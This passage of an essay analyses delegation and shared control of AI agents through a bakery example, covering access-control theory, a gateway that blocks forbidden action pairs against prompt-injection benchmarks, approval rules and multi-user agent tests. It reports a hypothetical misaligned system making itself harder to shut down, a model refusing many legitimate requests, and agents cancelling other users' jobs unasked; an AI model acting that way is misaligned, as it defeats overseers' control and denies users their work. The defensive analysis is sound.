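| No deletion and one test per command | Also any command that requires two rights, as Alice's does | Yes |
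| Attenuation and no circular creation | New agents with more rights than their creator, and types of agent that can create each other | Yes |
| Take-grant rules | Changing rights in any way except by four fixed rules | Yes, in linear time |

Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in the proof for commands that make only one change. They repaired the proof, and the main results stand. They also showed that the question remains undecidable in general for a named party and a named file, as when the owner asks whether the negotiating agent could ever use her bank account.

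### Taking and granting

The last row of the table comes from *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977). "Linear time" means that doubling the size of the system roughly doubles the running time. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the four rules of the take-grant model. A party with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other has. A party with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Any active party can also create a new party or give up rights it holds.

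These rules let rights travel further than they seem to. Suppose the purchasing agent may take rights from the sourcing agent, neither may grant the other anything, and only the purchasing agent can pay. The right to pay can still reach the sourcing agent if both cooperate:

1. The sourcing agent creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The purchasing agent takes the grant right over the folder from the sourcing agent.
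3. It uses that right to put the right to pay in the folder.
4. The sourcing agent takes the right to pay from the folder.

So the direction of a take or grant link doesn't matter between two cooperating agents, which is part of why the safety question is easy to answer here. Roughly, a program has to check whether a suitable path of these links connects the two parties. Often the right can leak, so a restriction that makes a system easy to analyse does not make it safe.

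Snyder counts a right as stolen if someone gets it without any original owner granting it, even if an owner was tricked into granting something else that made the theft possible. He also calculates the smallest number of parties who must act for a right to move. A leak that needs three firms to conspire is usually less worrying than one that needs a single careless agent. But this count can be misleading for AI agents, because three agents running on the same model may all be deceived by the same email.

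These results favour limits on the kinds of delegation over limits on the number of agents and resources, at least for predicting where authority can go. In the take-grant model, the safety question can be answered in linear time even if agents can create others without limit. Under the general rules, a ban on creating anything makes the question answerable in principle, but still very hard. Harrison and colleagues note that every real system has a maximum size, but that this doesn't make the question easy to decide. For example, five agents with ten resources and four possible rights give 200 yes-or-no entries, and so 2²⁰⁰ possible tables. A clever program doesn't have to check every table, but limiting the system to five agents does little to make the problem easier.

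The theorems concern the hardest cases, so a bakery's three agents may still be easy to check by hand. Caps also limit costs and leave a person less to supervise, benefits that these models don't include. But someone who wants to know whether the negotiating agent can ever gain access to the bank account should look first at the rules for passing on rights.

### Checking actions against the session's history

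The classical models track who has which rights. But a payment agent may legitimately hold two rights that it should never use together, so what has already happened also matters. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary policy software judges each request separately, so it can allow an agent to read a confidential file and, an hour later, allow the same agent to send a message outside the company.

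The forbidden pairs in Muruaga's design address this. A gateway outside the model records which types of action have occurred in the session. If the drafter has changed a payee's details and the submitter then asks to pay, the gateway finds the pair on its list and refuses. The rule applies across agents because the record covers the whole session. The gateway can also forbid longer sequences. For example, if an agent has read a confidential file and copied it into a shared document, the gateway can stop it from sending that document to a colleague's agent, even if no two of these steps form a forbidden pair.

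Some older rules also depend on history. A "Chinese Wall" policy, from finance, bars someone who has seen one client's data from seeing a competitor's. Under this policy, an agent at the negotiating firm that had read the bakery's price ceiling could not access the rival's account. Muruaga's list would not catch that conflict because it covers combinations of actions, not clients.

He proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list is complete, meaning that for every forbidden outcome it contains at least one pair of actions which that outcome requires. If a forbidden outcome did occur, both actions in some listed pair must have taken place. But when the agent requested the second action, the first was already in the record, so the gateway would have refused.

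The argument also requires the gateway to handle requests one at a time, because two agents asking at the same moment might each find the record empty. The list must stay fixed during the session, and every forbidden outcome must take at least two actions. The rival bakery loses its Monday slot through a single "accept", so there is no pair to put on the list.

### What the check blocked and what it cost

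Muruaga tested the whole design, including its limits on scope and its check that each action fits the declared task, on 3,154 instances. Of these, 99 are delegation chains of two to eight steps, which all gave the expected result, and 43 are variants of attacks he designed. The rest come from three public agent-security test sets: InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo. Two groups, of 949 and 609 instances, use the same AgentDojo tasks, so the total counts some material twice.

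| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the design | With it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive (200) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy (200) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
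| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In the AgentDojo attacks, the test software inserted the malicious action after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether the attack would have deceived a model. The design did best against data theft, which normally takes two steps, reading and sending, and worst against direct harm, where one permitted action is enough. The lower figures for destruction and manipulation come from the check against the declared task, not from the forbidden pairs.

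The completeness condition mattered a great deal. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. Four AgentDojo attacks also got through because the list lacked the pair "read, then delete". Each setting needed only three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences, but he wrote those lists for test sets whose attacks were already known, while a bakery has to guess which attacks its list should cover.

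He measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 still finished the user's task in the 949 AgentDojo instances. The rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusal and to 58.8% with simulated approval. In the travel tasks, simulated approval left it unchanged at about 60%. These drops reflect the whole design, so the forbidden pairs account for only part of them, but the simulation leaves out the delay and fatigue of real human approval.

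A rule against reading business data and then messaging outsiders would stop most data theft, but it would soon block the bakery's negotiating agent, which does both all day. The design lets the owner exempt a pair of actions when the declared task clearly needs both. The agent can then work, but the rule no longer protects her from it.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) also found that rules about combinations matter. They tested three ways of enforcing the same policy in 20 scenarios: a logic program, hand-written checks and a language model following written rules. All three judged every scenario correctly with the full rules, but performance dropped substantially when they removed the rules on combinations and on whether a tool behaves as described. The test was small, but the content of the rules seems to have mattered more than the kind of software applying them.

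Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can evade his record by waiting, because it restarts with each session. An agent could read a file on Monday and send it on Tuesday without being stopped. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a related problem in the standards agents use to make payments. Many violations arise only when retries, simultaneous sessions or reusable credentials interact, and are hard to foresee from single messages.

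### Approving one's own request through another agent

Nobody can list every bad combination, so one option is to ban a few kinds of delegation outright. The payment fraud is an argument for banning self-approval. A human clerk can't sign as her own supervisor, but agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", according to an analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*.

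The simplest rule against self-approval compares the requester's name with the approver's. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, can block people from publishing versions they wrote, even if they have the rank to approve other people's. Under such a rule, the drafter can't validate its own order, but it can start a copy of itself under another name and ask the copy to do so. A stronger ban would require that the requester not control the approver. The approval should also apply to one exact order, so that nobody can change the account number afterwards. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an approval for a program similarly specifies the exact code that may run.

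If the stronger ban applied to every second opinion, it would rule out some useful checks, since a copy of the drafter can still catch a misplaced decimal point. The owner could keep such checks as long as they don't count as approval. Information can also get lost when agents divide work. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) tested 100 variants of the identity and money-laundering checks that banks perform. When several agents shared a task, 56–85% of the facts needed to follow the rules got lost between them with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 3–6% with gpt-4.1-mini. This loss may therefore shrink as models improve.

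Self-approval is hard to detect across firms. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a bank's payment agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent that settle a payment using only technical credentials. Neither company has a record that ties each act to the agent that performed it and the authority behind it. Such a bank can't tell whether the same party controls the requester and the approver. It can avoid the problem by accepting approval for large payments only from the owner's phone.

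### Delegating in a circle

In circular delegation, authority returns to a party that already passed it on. Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent asks the sourcing agent to find a mill, and the sourcing agent asks the negotiator. The negotiator then asks the purchasing agent to choose one, because it knows the bakery's needs. Either each agent waits for another, or they repeat the cycle and the owner pays for it. Circular delegation can also make it look as if a second party had endorsed a request.

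There is also a theoretical reason to avoid circles. In the decidable systems that Bishop describes, two types of agent cannot create each other, even indirectly. Ravi Sandhu proved that without this restriction, safety in the same family of systems becomes undecidable. His reading list *The safety problem in access control* includes this result. The restriction still allows an agent to create more agents of its own type, so a purchasing agent could copy itself.

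Banning every return up the chain would block sensible work. For example, the negotiating agent can't pay the mill's deposit but the purchasing agent can, so the negotiating agent should be able to send that step back. A narrower rule would allow questions and finished work to go back up the chain, but would bar a party from receiving the same task again from someone further down.

Within one system, a program can detect a circle of delegation by checking whether the same agent and task appear twice in the record. Between firms, each agent may see only the agents it deals with directly, and each new task gets its own identifier. A purchasing agent might then not recognise that its own request had come back, and could mistake it for a new customer's. An identifier that stayed with the job from the start would expose most circles without naming anyone, unless an agent removed it.

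### Hiding the principal

A mill that receives an order from the negotiating agent may not know that the bakery is behind it. Tallam notes that policy software often reduces a delegation chain to its most recent caller, so principals can disappear even when nobody is trying to hide them. A ban on hidden principals would help the mill decide whether the agent has authority to order. It would also help the negotiating firm notice that it is working for two rival bakeries and make self-approval easier to spot.

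But there are honest reasons for secrecy. Buyers have long used brokers so that sellers won't raise the price when they learn who wants the goods. The mill might charge more if it knew the bakery had run out of flour. The sourcing firm may also want to hide its best negotiator's name from its clients. Full disclosure to everyone in the chain would end both practices and spread the owner's business details to firms she has never dealt with.

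A milder ban would let a principal stay anonymous to the other side as long as she could be traced. The owner's bank, for example, could certify that the order was placed for a real customer and reveal her name in a dispute. Firms such as the mill could enforce this fairly easily by refusing any order without a certificate. A false principal is harder to detect than a missing one. If the rival sets up a shell company to hire the agent, the certificate will be genuine but of little use.

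### Authority that nobody can withdraw

If a bakery owner can't revoke the authority she delegated to an agent, it can keep ordering flour after the bakery closes. A ban on irrevocable authority would limit this, as well as the damage from stolen credentials and helper agents that go wrong.

Revocation conflicts with some of the restrictions that make rights easy to analyse. For instance, limiting each command to one test makes a system decidable when nobody can delete anything, but without deletion nobody can revoke a right. Take-grant rules let a party give up its own rights over others, but no rule lets the owner cancel a right that she granted to an agent and that the agent then passed on.

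The ban would do more harm if it covered deals already made. A mill that turns away other customers to reserve the early Monday slot needs to know that the bakery can't cancel on Sunday night. The owner should be able to stop her agent from making new promises without undoing those it has already made. Even new authority sometimes has to be hard to withdraw. A mill might agree to start milling a special flour only if an agent has firm authority to release the payment on delivery. The bakery could instead put the money in escrow with an outside party that pays once the flour arrives.

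Part of this ban is easy to check across firms. Tallam's design counts only permissions that haven't expired, and a recipient can refuse any grant without an expiry date. It is harder to know beforehand whether a firm will obey a cancellation. The owner could issue a harmless permission, cancel it and see whether it still works, but a passed test wouldn't prove much about the firm's own sub-agents.

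### Getting others to do what one may not do

Suppose the owner has told her purchasing agent not to look at the rival's orders. The agent hires a market-research agent that already has access to them and asks it when the rival gets its flour. Narrowing the scope that the purchasing agent passes on would not help, because the market-research agent uses its own access. A rule that agents may not delegate what they are forbidden to do themselves would prevent this.

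Taken literally, a ban on delegating what an agent may not do itself would forbid some very useful delegation. A purchasing agent may not certify that flour is free of nuts, so it hires a laboratory. California's rule against delegation makes an exception for this case. The ban needs to distinguish acts the agent isn't qualified to perform from acts it has been told not to perform. The laboratory has the licence the agent lacks, so nobody objects to its testing the flour. But an owner's instruction not to look at a rival's orders applies whoever does the looking, so the agent may not delegate that task.

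One workable version is that the owner's prohibitions apply to everyone who works on the task. If the purchasing agent may not look at the rival's orders, neither may anyone it hires for the job, whatever other access they have. This causes few problems when the prohibition is clear, but when it is unclear, helpers will refuse harmless work or ask the owner about it. It also requires telling helpers what the owner has forbidden, which may itself reveal something. For example, a researcher who reads "do not look at the rival's orders" learns that the bakery is concerned about a rival.

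Even a complete record of rights wouldn't expose every violation, because information can be transferred without a transfer of rights, a distinction Bishop makes. If the researcher can read the rival's orders and the purchasing agent can read the researcher's report, the contents of the orders can reach the purchasing agent although its rights haven't changed. To detect this, someone would have to compare the prohibition, which is recorded in the bakery's system, with the list of the researcher's sources, which only the research firm has. The research firm may never have received the prohibition. The rival has the strongest reason to ask for the comparison but doesn't know that either record exists.

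## Shared control over an agent or an action

The rival baker would know more about the agents that affect her if she had a share in running them. Suppose the owner, the rival and a third baker from across the river decide to use one purchasing agent between them. *Shared control* is an arrangement in which two or more parties hold power over the same agent or action. The bakers have to settle what happens when they disagree, and they could do it in at least five ways:

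| Form | Rule | In the bakeries |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval | Nothing happens until everyone says yes | The agent may prepay a year of flour only after all three bakers approve |
| Threshold rule | An action needs the approval of at least k out of n parties | Any two of the three can approve a change of mill |
| Veto for each party | The action goes ahead unless someone objects | The agent announces the order at noon and places it at six unless a baker says no |
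| Divided domains | Each party decides alone on one subject | The owner chooses the flour, the rival sets delivery times and the third baker controls payments |
| Separate instructions | Each party directs the agent without consulting the others | Each baker tells the agent to get her the early Monday slot |

One baker can stop an action under either a unanimity rule or a veto rule, but the rules differ when a baker doesn't respond. If the third baker is on holiday, the order waits under unanimity but goes through under a veto rule.

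Divided domains resemble separation of duties, except that each baker can finish her part without the others. But a decision in one domain usually affects another. If the rival schedules a delivery for three in the morning, the third baker has to pay for the night driver. When the bakers give the agent separate instructions, they make no joint decision, so the agent has to decide what to do if all three want the same early slot.

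A group can also mix these forms. The bakers might require two approvals for a contract but let any one of them pause the agent.

### How often approvers get it wrong

Suppose five people check each action, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly approving a harmful one. If one approval is enough, a harmful action is blocked only when all five refuse, which has probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so it passes with probability 0.41. For rules that require k approvals, the probability that exactly j of the five approve is C(5, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁵⁻ʲ, where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of five. Adding these probabilities for every j from k to 5 gives the middle column below. The last column assumes that each approver also wrongly refuses a good action with probability 0.1.

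| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful action passes | Good action blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.00046 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.00046 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring all five approvals almost never lets a harmful action through, but it blocks two in five good actions. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, requiring four approvals instead of three makes sense when a harmful action does more than nine times as much damage as blocking a good one. Requiring five instead of four makes sense only when the harmful action does more than 729 times as much damage. Releasing a dangerous virus could meet that threshold, but ordering flour would not.

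These probabilities hold only if the approvers make their mistakes independently. Five copies of one model that read the same forged email may all believe it. If they always err together, a harmful action passes with probability 0.1 under every rule and a good one is blocked with probability 0.1, so the other four approvers add expense without reducing errors. Even a 1% chance that the same email deceives all five means that unanimity lets the harmful action through at least 1% of the time, a thousand times the probability in the table.

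*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents made this kind of shared mistake. After a shared warning, the agents kept avoiding a road that was less crowded, while people took it. Travel times averaged about 96 minutes in groups made up only of agents, and between 61 and 71 minutes in mixed groups of the same size. The study attributes the pattern to similar models responding to the same information. Choosing a road differs from approving a payment, so the experiment can't show how often five approvers would fail together. But it gives the bakers a reason to use different models, or to have one approver phone the mill instead of reading the email.

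A veto, however, works only if the people who hold it are paying attention. Suppose each of five veto-holders reads half of the agent's announcements and misjudges a tenth of the harmful ones she reads. She fails to stop a harmful action with probability 0.55, and all five fail with probability 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. They have the same formal power to block as under unanimity, but they let through about 5,000 times as many harmful actions.

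### When anyone can act alone

The first row of the table also describes groups with no approval rule, in which any member can go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such groups act too often even if every member wants only the common good. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin did, expecting a few to do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

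In their model, each person estimates the value of an action as its true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. This happens even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for the group, and the highest estimate tends to be further off in a larger group. If each baker alone can move the joint account to a cheaper mill, the baker who most overrates that mill makes the decision for all of them.

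The same thing happens in reverse when any member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and cite vetoes by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example, though they accept that some of these vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistaken estimates.

They suggest several remedies. The members can share what they know, although people often still disagree afterwards. They can require a higher estimate before anyone acts alone. In one version of the model, each person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when two people are able to act, and above 1 when four are. Or they can hold a majority vote, which in effect relies on the middle estimate and in the five-person model comes close to the best possible result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias towards action, though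 that person could still make mistakes.

An agent can raise its threshold for acting without communicating with the others, which makes this approach attractive for AI agents. But each agent needs some idea of how many others could act, and an agent that sees only its neighbours in a delegation chain may not know this.

A serious objection from history is that many people we now admire acted alone against the judgement of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and concede that their advice might not have worked well in the past. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that some extra unilateral action did good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* relies on their concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes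 the common belief that the curse affects any group of agents, however they reason. That fits the original paper, in which rational agents who take the problem into account can largely correct for it.

The objection also applies to the bakers. If every action needed two of their three votes, two bakers could stop the third from telling customers about contaminated flour. They would do better to require votes for contracts and payments and let each baker decide whether to warn customers.

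### The case for sharing powerful systems

Critch and Krueger favor shared control of powerful AI systems. If two companies or countries each fear that the other will be first to control such a system, both have reason to rush and cut back on safety. A system that both can steer would ease that pressure. It could also restrain unusual risk-taking. One group might accept some danger to the whole world for the sake of its political aims, but a second group with different aims would face the same danger with no reason to accept it, and so would push for safety.

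To make this work, they suggest giving each stakeholder control over part of a system's execution. In their example, the Alpha Institute worries that the Beta Institute might take risks with a new technology, so each institute gives the other some direct control over how it uses the technology. The simplest version is a program that needs passwords from several people before it runs. Institutions that don't trust passwords could split a trained system into physically separate parts and each keep one. For the bakers, the equivalent would be a payment that needs a code from each of their phones.

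This could also make a system useless if the stakeholders keep switching off their parts. Critch and Krueger therefore consider different rules for shutting a system down. Some systems might require all stakeholders to agree, while others might let any one of them do it alone. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a system has become dangerous and each of five overseers fails to notice with probability 0.1. If all five must agree to stop it, it keeps running with probability 0.41. If any one can stop it, it keeps running with probability only 0.00001. But if each overseer also mistakes a safe system for a dangerous one with probability 0.1, this second rule will shut down a safe system with probability 0.41 at each review.

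The bakers lose an hour if their system is shut down needlessly. Shutting down a system that runs hospitals or the power supply could be a disaster, and somebody who gained access to the switch could use it for blackmail. Critch and Krueger conclude that only secure and trustworthy institutions should hold such a switch, and that others should be able to take it away from them. They also see these risks as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

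Critch and Krueger recommend that committees overseeing an AI system be able to discuss it where it can't observe them. If a misaligned system learned that one overseer had proposed shutting it down and the others had voted against it, it could make itself harder to shut down before the next attempt.

More collaboration may not always be safer. Agents that share control may come to depend on each other, so that one failure causes all of them to fail (fragility). Their operations can interact in ways that produce unexpected errors (interference). They can gain too much power over everyone else (collusion) or persuade each other of the same mistake (groupthink). Responsibility can also become diffuse. Groupthink reduces the benefit of having several overseers, since five who have persuaded each other are closer to one overseer than to five. The overseers could reduce it by each writing down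 their vote before the discussion starts.

### Controllers who expect different things

People who share an agent may disagree about facts as well as goals. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what the agent should do in that case. They look for *Pareto-optimal* plans, which can't be changed to make one principal better off, by her own estimate, without making another worse off.

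In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

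The usual method, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, gives each person's interests a fixed weight, but a robot that follows it can't carry out the plan. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the colour, splitting scores highest when r is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range the same person gets the whole cake. Two options tie at each boundary, but Critch and Russell show that breaking the tie by colour doesn't help enough.

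The paper's main theorem replaces the fixed weights with weights that depend on what the agent observes. To be Pareto-optimal, an agent must judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and multiply her starting weight by the probability she had given to what the agent has since observed. Suppose the owner and the rival start with equal weights, and the owner gives flour prices an 80% chance of rising in any month while the rival gives them 40%. After prices rise three months in a row, the ratio of their weights is 0.8³ to 0.4³, or 8 to 1. The agent now gives the owner's interests eight times as much weight as the rival's in every decision, including who gets the early slot. If the two had held the same beliefs, their weights would have stayed equal.

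Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but they can't both be right. Whatever the colour, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40. An observer who thinks both colours are equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15 from the bet.

A principal who loses influence will also want to renegotiate. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such deals last only if the principals still honour them once the bets are settled. They also assume that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees, and they leave active control of the agent after it starts to future work. Three bakers who meet every week would be unlikely to leave the arrangement unchanged while one of them lost her influence. The theorem is more useful for explaining why people might agree to share an agent. Critch's main motive was to make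 joint ownership attractive enough for rival nations to choose it over a race.

### Paying the same agent separately

When the bakers give separate instructions, they may also pay for different results. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies several principals who each offer rewards to one agent without coordinating. The principals see the results but not what the agent did. "Agent" here has its older economic meaning of a person or firm. In the bakers' case, it would be the sourcing firm, which responds to payment even if its software does not.

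When principals make separate offers to an agent, together they spend no more on rewards than is needed to get the agent to act as it does, but that action may still be the wrong one. Separate offers work as well as a joint offer if the principals, acting together, would lose nothing by being unable to watch the agent. Otherwise, separate offers generally lead to a worse result than a joint offer.

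An agent shared by several principals often puts in too little effort. In the model, each of J principals weighs only 1/J of the group's gain from more effort against the full extra cost of encouraging it. Suppose another hour of searching would save the three bakers $30 in total, and it would take $20 to get the firm to do it. They would pay if they decided together, but a baker deciding alone would pay $20 to save $10, so each leaves it to the others.

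One remedy is an intermediary who takes the bakers' offers and is the only one to deal with the firm. Bernheim and Whinston stress that the bakers must have no way to approach the firm directly, because anyone who can do so can undo what the others have offered. An intermediary would also help with instructions. If a shared agent takes orders from one manager, whom all three bakers have to convince, it never has to choose between contradictory messages.

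### Tests with several users

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models handled several simulated users at once in three office tasks. In the first task, users of different rank gave instructions, some of which conflicted. Conflict lowered accuracy for nearly every model. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3's from 94.2% to 91.2%.

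The second task was to guard confidential records while answering people who were entitled to see them. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, because it refused many legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. That decline would worry the bakers, because their shared agent holds all three order books and talks to each baker every week.

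In the third task, a model had to find a meeting time by asking everyone when they were free. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Its success rate was 85.2% when users revealed all of their availability at first and 75.0% when they revealed only part of it.

These tests had right answers because a stated rule set who outranked whom and who could see what. The three bakers are equals, so somebody has to choose how to compromise. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) examined who makes that choice. Two users rated five options, and in the main cases two reasonable rules picked different winners. For example, two bakers might rate one flour 10 and 3 and another 6 and 6. The first flour has the higher total, but the less satisfied baker is better off with the second.

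When the users only asked for a recommendation, the models picked one option in 93% to 98% of these cases, which settled the compromise for the users. When the users said they wanted to make that choice themselves, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus never picked an option, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so once in 1,200 cases. The models nearly always explained which approach would lead to which result and asked the users to decide. When the users handed over the choice, the models always picked, but different models favoured different kinds of compromise. The bakers can therefore keep the decision by adding one sentence to their instructions. Without it, whose flour they get may depend on which model they use.

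One shared agent can still serve a group better than separate ones. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, and a team of separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. In the larger teams, many agents never did anything. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

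The advantage of a shared agent can depend on how the separate agents are instructed. In a test with a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5% of cases and the shared agent in 84.3%. After Paliskara and colleagues gave the separate agents stricter booking instructions, their success rate rose to 95.3%. The bakers might get much of the benefit of a shared agent from separate agents with clear rules.

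### The people still outside

Suppose the shared agent works perfectly: it keeps the three bakers' secrets, compromises as they wish and makes no mistakes for any of them. It can earn one of them an extra dollar by pushing a fourth bakery out of its delivery slot, which would cost that bakery $1,000. Pareto optimality among the three controllers requires the agent to do this, because it makes one of them better off without hurting the other two.

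The shared agent can refuse only if one of its controllers cares about the fourth baker or a rule forbids the act. In Yang and colleagues' formal description, a shared agent maximises a weighted sum of its users' interests, choosing only from actions that a policy allows. The fourth baker's interests have no weight in the sum, but the policy could still protect her.

Tests of loyalty won't reveal the problem. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) offers a 75-item benchmark that checks whether an agent stays loyal to its principal while talking to a counterparty, such as a vendor, who may press it for information or concessions. The bakers would benefit from knowing this before they send an agent to the mill, but the fourth baker takes no part in these conversations. The clinic test comes closer, because it counts a success only if the displaced patient gets a new appointment.

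Competitors that share an agent can also end up acting as a cartel. Buying flour together may be harmless, and one van for three bakeries saves fuel. But the agent learns what each baker pays and how much she sells, and the bakers may be tempted to let it set the price of bread as well. Prices can rise even if the bakers never make an agreement with each other. Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, model rival firms that each decide independently to hire the same agent to market their goods. They find an equilibrium (a situation in which no firm gains by changing only its own choices) where every firm pays the agent a commission and charges the cartel price, so customers pay more. The result shows only that this can happen.

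Critch and Krueger warn that sharing control to avoid races may be hard to reconcile with the letter and spirit of antitrust law. Critch later raised a similar worry that research on cooperation between AI systems could help them collude in ways that exclude humans.

A defender of shared control might answer that more people should share it. The rival lost her slot because she had no say, and now she has a say. If the fourth baker joins too, the agent will have to consider her. Adding members sometimes works. Suppose a plan earns the members of the group $600 in total and costs ten bakeries $100 each. When three of the ten are members, the group bears $300 of the cost and goes ahead, although everyone together loses $400. With seven members, it bears $700 and drops the plan. If a danger threatens everybody, like those that concern Critch and Krueger, even a small group bears some of the harm,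 and a larger one bears more.

The answer is weaker when the harm falls on one person. Six more members won't help the fourth baker if she isn't among them. Even if she is, a majority can vote to take her slot. A veto would protect her, but everyone else would want one too. If each member independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good action, three members with vetoes will block 27% of good actions, ten will block 65% and twenty will block 88%.

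It also matters who joins. Once every baker in town is on the committee, the bakers no longer harm each other, but this is the worst membership for customers because they have nowhere else to buy bread. Bostrom and colleagues raise the related question of whether a vote should include everyone an action would affect or only those able to carry it out. They leave the question open, and note that the people able to act are often easier to identify.

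The bakers can't put every customer on their committee. They could give a consumer group a veto over one kind of action, such as using one baker's prices to set another's, and this would rarely delay flour purchases. The veto would not protect the supplier's employee whose private number the negotiating agent stored. She belongs to no group the bakers would think to invite, and they don't know the agent has her number.

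## How delegation helps or harms third parties

The employee whose number the negotiating agent stored is one of many third parties in the bakery example. It helps to group them by how delegation affects them, because a protection that works for one group may do nothing for another.

| Third parties | How the effect reaches them | In the bakery's story |
|---|---|---|
| Those the agent deals with | Through a deal or a message | The flour supplier gains a regular customer, but may not know which bakery it is |
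| Rivals | Through lost customers, supplies or terms | The rival bakery gets its flour after lunch |
| People whose data is used | Through what an agent collects, stores or infers | The supplier's employee has her private number on file at a firm she has never heard of |
| People who depend on a shared resource | Through crowding or depletion | A café waits days for a quote because agents have filled the mill's inbox |
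| The general public | Through prices and side effects | Bread gets cheaper, and a delivery van wakes the street at half past five |

One person can belong to several groups, and the effects can be good or bad. The employee might buy her bread at the bakery.

Computer scientists have mostly studied whether an agent does what its user wants. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that they have neglected the people an agent deals with, whom agency law has always considered. For example, a supplier needs to know that an agent has a principal in order to decide whether to do business with that principal. Riedl and Desai would count this kind of disclosure as part of a shopping agent's honesty. It would help the supplier but not the other groups in the table, who take no part in the conversation.

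### Losing out and being wronged

Suppose the early Monday slot is worth $60 a week to the bakery owner and $100 to her rival, who sells more bread before work. When the supplier swaps their slots, the two bakeries together are $40 a week worse off. Most people would still say the owner didn't wrong the rival. The slot was the supplier's to offer, and the rival could have signed a contract for it.

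The employee may suffer no measurable loss if nobody ever calls. But the agent took something she had a claim to control without anyone asking her. Whether an act wrongs someone is therefore a separate question from how much it harms them.

One good reason to tolerate losses through competition is that a rule protecting every business from losing customers or suppliers would keep new bakeries from opening, which would hurt people who buy bread. This reason doesn't justify every method of competing. If the negotiating agent had won the same slot by falsely telling the supplier that the rival was about to go bankrupt, the lie would have wronged the rival.

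Speed makes the case less clear. The rival would have outbid the owner, but the agent closed the deal before the rival knew that anyone wanted her slot. The result is wasteful, but it wrongs the rival only if someone owed her a chance to respond, and without a contract it is hard to say who did.

### Free bargaining and the people outside it

Economists use *externality* to mean a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in a decision. Bargaining doesn't always fix a harmful one. The rival could pay the owner $80 a week to give the slot back, and both would be better off, but the rival would first have to know who took it. Even people who are invited to bargain aren't always protected.

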